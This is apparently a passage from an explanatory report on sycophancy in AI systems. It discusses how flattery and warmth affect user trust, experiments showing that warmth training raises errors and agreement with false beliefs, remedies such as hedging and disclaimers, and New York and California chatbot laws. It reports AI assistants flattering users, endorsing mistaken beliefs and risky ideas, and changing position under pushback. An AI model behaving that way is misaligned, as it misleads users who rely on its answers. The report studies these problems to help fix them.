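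Lower trust is therefore not the same as better calibration. In this example, making users more suspicious helps only if it reduces the share of wrong answers they follow by more than four times as much as it reduces the share of right answers they follow. The threshold depends on the assistant's accuracy, and users who are more accurate alone than the assistant benefit from relying on it less. The example also assumes that users working alone are equally likely to be right on every question. In practice, they may also do worse on the questions the assistant gets wrong, which would make suspicion even less useful.

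A trusting disposition doesn't necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

### When flattery is a useful warning

Users can tell right answers from wrong ones only if they can observe a difference between them. The validity of a cue is how closely it correlates with the property it suggests. A confident tone is a valid cue to accuracy if an assistant's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. If the assistant sounds equally confident about everything, its tone doesn't help users judge which answers are right.

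People respond even to cues that have no bearing on whether information is accurate. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *AI talking science*, showed 1,059 people in Germany equivalent information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either all at once or as a chat that unfolded gradually with typing indicators. People who saw the chat found the information more credible and its source more objective and trustworthy, whether the source was an AI or a scientist.

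Flattery could be a warning sign or mere noise. Suppose that 20 of the 100 answers in the earlier example flatter the user, who rejects all of those and follows the other 80. Following everything would give 80 correct answers. Rejecting the flattering ones has these results:

| Link between flattery and errors | Flattering answers that are right | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 | 74 |
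| Moderate | 12 of 20 | 78 |
| Strong | 8 of 20 | 82 |

In the middle row, 40% of the flattering answers are wrong, compared with 15% of the others, so flattery does indicate a higher risk of error. Rejecting the flattering answers is still a mistake, because they are right more often than the user would be alone. It is better to check them, if checking takes little effort.

For everyday compliments, the evidence points towards the top row. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and agreement are nearly independent inside language models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 often overpraised in moral discussions but hardly ever in chemistry. A compliment may therefore depend more on the topic than on the quality of the answer. If an assistant opens every reply with "Great question!", the phrase doesn't help the user tell one reply from another.

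Flattery is probably more informative when it comes with another cue, such as a sudden change of position after the user objects. An assistant that praises a good essay and a bad one equally gives users a reason to distrust its feedback on essays, though not necessarily its arithmetic.

### Training for warmth can cost accuracy

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) provides strong evidence that tone and errors can be linked. Ibrahim and colleagues told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with more empathy, informality and validating language, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

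The warm models made more errors than the originals. The gap widened when users sounded sad or stated a false belief:

| Question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 7.4 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

In the worked example, a loss of 7.4 points would reduce the number of right answers from 80 to about 73. The range in the paper's abstract, 10 to 30 points, is well above the average for plain questions.

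Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for the smallest model, so they hadn't simply become less capable. A developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only slightly, to 7.0 points.

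This can be consistent with the finding that praise and agreement are nearly independent inside models, because ordinary training may not separate two behaviours even when they are separable. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models that learn from human text may learn warmth and accommodation together. Their definition of warmth also included validating language, which is close to agreement, so their result does not show that compliments alone cause errors.

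The models in this experiment are now old, and commercial developers may use more careful methods, so the link between warmth and lower accuracy may not hold for newer models. Even if it does, it is of little use to someone in the middle of a conversation, because the researchers found it by comparing a model with its original version, which users can rarely do.

### Removing the praise but not the bias

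Developers can find praise more easily than biased agreement, so they might remove only the praise. That could make the assistant seem more honest than it is, because Sun and Wang found that agreement seemed more genuine without compliments.

The worked example shows when this would hurt users. Suppose a flattering assistant's users follow 85% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and get 79 questions correct. Without the praise, they trust it more and follow 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Their over-reliance rate rises by 20 points, but they get 81 correct because most of the answers they used to reject were right.

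The result reverses if the assistant is usually wrong. With 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones, the same change in reliance would leave users with four fewer correct answers. This may happen when a novice has a mistaken theory about a faulty program and the assistant endorses it. Removing only the praise is therefore most dangerous when users bring false beliefs and the assistant tends to confirm them.

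The case for removing unearned praise is still fairly strong. The main benefit of such praise as a warning would be to protect people from bad advice, but even explicit warnings did not reliably reduce a sycophantic assistant's influence. A pleasing manner may also make bad advice more persuasive, as it seemed to in Yazan and colleagues' quiz.

Unearned praise also misinforms people about themselves. The reader with the credit card debt gets sound advice, but if the praise convinces them they have a gift for managing money, they may take more risks with their next bonus. A developer who keeps the flattery as a warning sign is asking users to spot a fault the developer already knows about and could fix.

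Developers still need to check whether the assistant deserves the praise. They could ask it the same question as a supporter, an opponent and someone with no opinion, and compare the answers before and after changing its tone. If the answers still lean towards the user after the change, a rise in perceived honesty is a problem because users would be giving the assistant more credit for honesty than it has earned.

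### Comparing the remedies

The remedy with the best evidence is changing how the model behaves. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, students fixed programs far better with the less sycophantic chatbot, although most noticed no sycophancy. This remedy works even for users who never think about the assistant's honesty.

Its drawback is that people may trust the result less, as they did with Naveed and Fain's objective assistant, and so rely too little on a better assistant. But greater accuracy can make up for a good deal of lost trust. If an assistant improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 90, while its users go from following 90% of its answers to following 80%, they get 82 right instead of 77. They would be worse off only if they followed fewer than about 68% of its answers.

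It may be possible to train a model to be warm without making it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

#### Saying when an answer is uncertain

An assistant could also help users by expressing doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. This would address the resolution and specificity of trust, which a general change in tone cannot do. Suppose the assistant hedges on 20 of its 100 answers, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. Users who rejected all 20 would get 82 correct, as in the bottom row of the table on flattery. Users who looked up all 20 and found the right answers would get 92 correct.

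These figures are only arithmetic, and they assume the hedges are valid cues. If the assistant hedged at random, users who rejected the hedged answers would get 74 correct, fewer than if they had followed every answer. A sycophantic assistant might also hedge just because the user objects. Developers would need to check that hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, and then measure which answers people follow, since users may ignore a hedge or reject an answer that is still probably right.

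#### General disclaimers

A disclaimer that appears with every answer cannot show which answers are wrong. In January 2026, Greussing and colleagues recorded ChatGPT's disclaimer as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." At best, such a notice leads people to check more. If it only makes them more sceptical of every answer, they move from the first row of the worked example to the second.

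In a preregistered experiment, Greussing and colleagues tested a disclaimer on 508 people in Germany, who read a chat about sunscreen with a fictional assistant called ChatAI. Some first learned that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might suffer. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI (p = 0.114) or how credible they found its information (p = 0.152). It made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but by less than the smallest difference the researchers had decided would matter. Participants' existing attitudes to chatbots were much more closely related to their ratings than the disclaimer was.

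Many participants may not have absorbed the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they remembered it. Excluding those who failed did not produce a significant effect. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect of 0.18, the amount by which the sycophancy banner lowered moral trust. The data also come from October 2023, when chatbots were less familiar.

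The result is less discouraging than it sounds because the information in the chat was correct, so a disclaimer that lowered trust would have made that trust less appropriate. A better test would include correct and incorrect answers and measure whether the disclaimer led people to check or reject the incorrect ones. Greussing and colleagues did not measure behaviour. They suggest trying warnings about specific claims in place of the disclaimer.

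#### Asking before validating

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warning banners had little effect on people's judgment, and they recommend changing the assistant's replies instead. The assistant could present several points of view, or ask questions that help users think a problem through before it validates them. They did not test this, but *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* compared something similar with two kinds of sycophancy.

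The study's 31 participants each discussed three dilemmas with an AI assistant, such as whether to tell a friend that her fiancé had been unfaithful. One version praised their choice, one avoided judging it, and one set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option and asked whether they had considered both sides. Participants' confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points with the praising version, 8.4 with the one that avoided judgment and 4.7 with the questioning one.

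The questions limited the rise in people's confidence but hardly affected their decisions, which changed in only about 3 of all 93 sessions (3.2%). The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the smaller rise in confidence was better calibrated. The questioning version also gave more balanced information than the praising one, so either the questions or the balance could explain the smaller rise.

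The version that avoided judgment told people that the decision was theirs and that whatever they chose was valid. Most found this insincere, while some took it as quiet approval. An assistant that stops flattering its users can therefore still seem dishonest if it replaces the praise with a refusal to say anything useful.

#### Personality settings

Some developers let users choose the assistant's personality, which could suit both people who want encouragement and people who find it irritating. According to LaMontagne, the MIT researchers studying numerical and verbal sycophancy see a possible use for this at work, where an unconfident new employee might benefit from a more encouraging assistant, while an experienced manager might trust a plainer one more.

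People may choose the manner they like rather than the one that helps them judge advice. Lee and See cite evidence that dominant people prefer software that says "You should definitely do this", while submissive people prefer "Perhaps you should do this". Matching the wording to the person makes the software more acceptable but not more accurate. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, participants who had already made up their minds wanted validation, while those who were unsure preferred to be challenged. The people who choose a flattering setting may therefore be the least likely to reconsider a mistake.

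A personality setting may also change more than the tone. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used written instructions instead of training to make models warmer, the loss of accuracy was usually smaller and less consistent, but it reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs. Developers who offer a menu of personalities should therefore test whether all of them give the same answers. The choice is mostly a matter of taste if they do, but otherwise a user who picks "friendly" is unknowingly choosing a less accurate adviser.

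### What developers and legislators have done

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model had become too agreeable. LaMontagne gives the example that it would find a way to endorse a risky business idea. In its statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI acknowledged that "ChatGPT's default personality deeply affects the way you experience and trust it."

The episode shows that users can detect sycophancy when it is blatant and sudden, since they can compare the model with the previous version and share their experiences with one another. A milder or more gradual change would be harder to notice.

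Developers also have reasons to keep their assistants warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic has described wanting its models to have a "warm relationship" with users. These aims are compatible with honesty, but the warmth experiment suggests developers can't assume they will get both.

#### New York's ban on flattery

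New York has gone further than asking for warnings. In late October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051-B, a law to protect children from unsafe chatbot features (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the text of the bill, lists twelve kinds of feature. One is to "generate outputs that engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Others include claiming to have human emotions and encouraging children to keep conversations secret.

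The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Although it refers to "AI companions", it covers generative AI systems that converse in ordinary language and give ongoing, adaptive responses, which would include general assistants. It exempts tools that businesses use internally, as well as customer service and research tools that can't discuss anything else. Companies may offer the banned features only to users they have verified are not minors, so adults who don't verify their age should also get the restricted version.

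The act defines neither flattery nor sycophancy, although the attorney general can issue further rules. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a ban on flattering or people-pleasing replies "built to keep kids engaged", but the act's clause on flattery isn't limited to replies designed for that purpose. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck says that several categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

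Enforcement will probably be difficult, because even two very experienced teachers agreed only moderately on which replies contained excessive praise. A company that wants to be safe might remove all praise, including the praise a child deserves for finally understanding fractions.

The law also creates the temptation described earlier. The word "sycophancy" appears to cover both compliments and biased agreement, but compliments are much easier to prove. If officials enforce the law only against compliments, companies will have a much stronger reason to remove praise than to remove biased agreement.

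#### Disclosures and audits in California

Ibrahim and colleagues cite California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, and New York's bill as examples of legislation that considers warning labels. The New York text they cite regulates what the chatbot may do and does not require a label. Gluck sees this as part of a wider move by states from requiring basic disclosures and crisis protocols to regulating how chatbots are designed. The experiments support that move, since the banner that only told people they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect.

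California has since added more rules for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the bills signed in September 2026 include limits on chatbot sessions. Levy adds that developers must assess the risks their models pose to children, show how they have tried to eliminate those risks, and submit to an independent audit.

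An audit is better suited to finding biased agreement than a complaint about a single conversation. An auditor can pose as hundreds of children with opposite beliefs, ask the same question each time and count how often the answer changes. Whether California's audits will do this depends on what the auditors have to look for. A check limited to compliments or explicit content would miss biased agreement.
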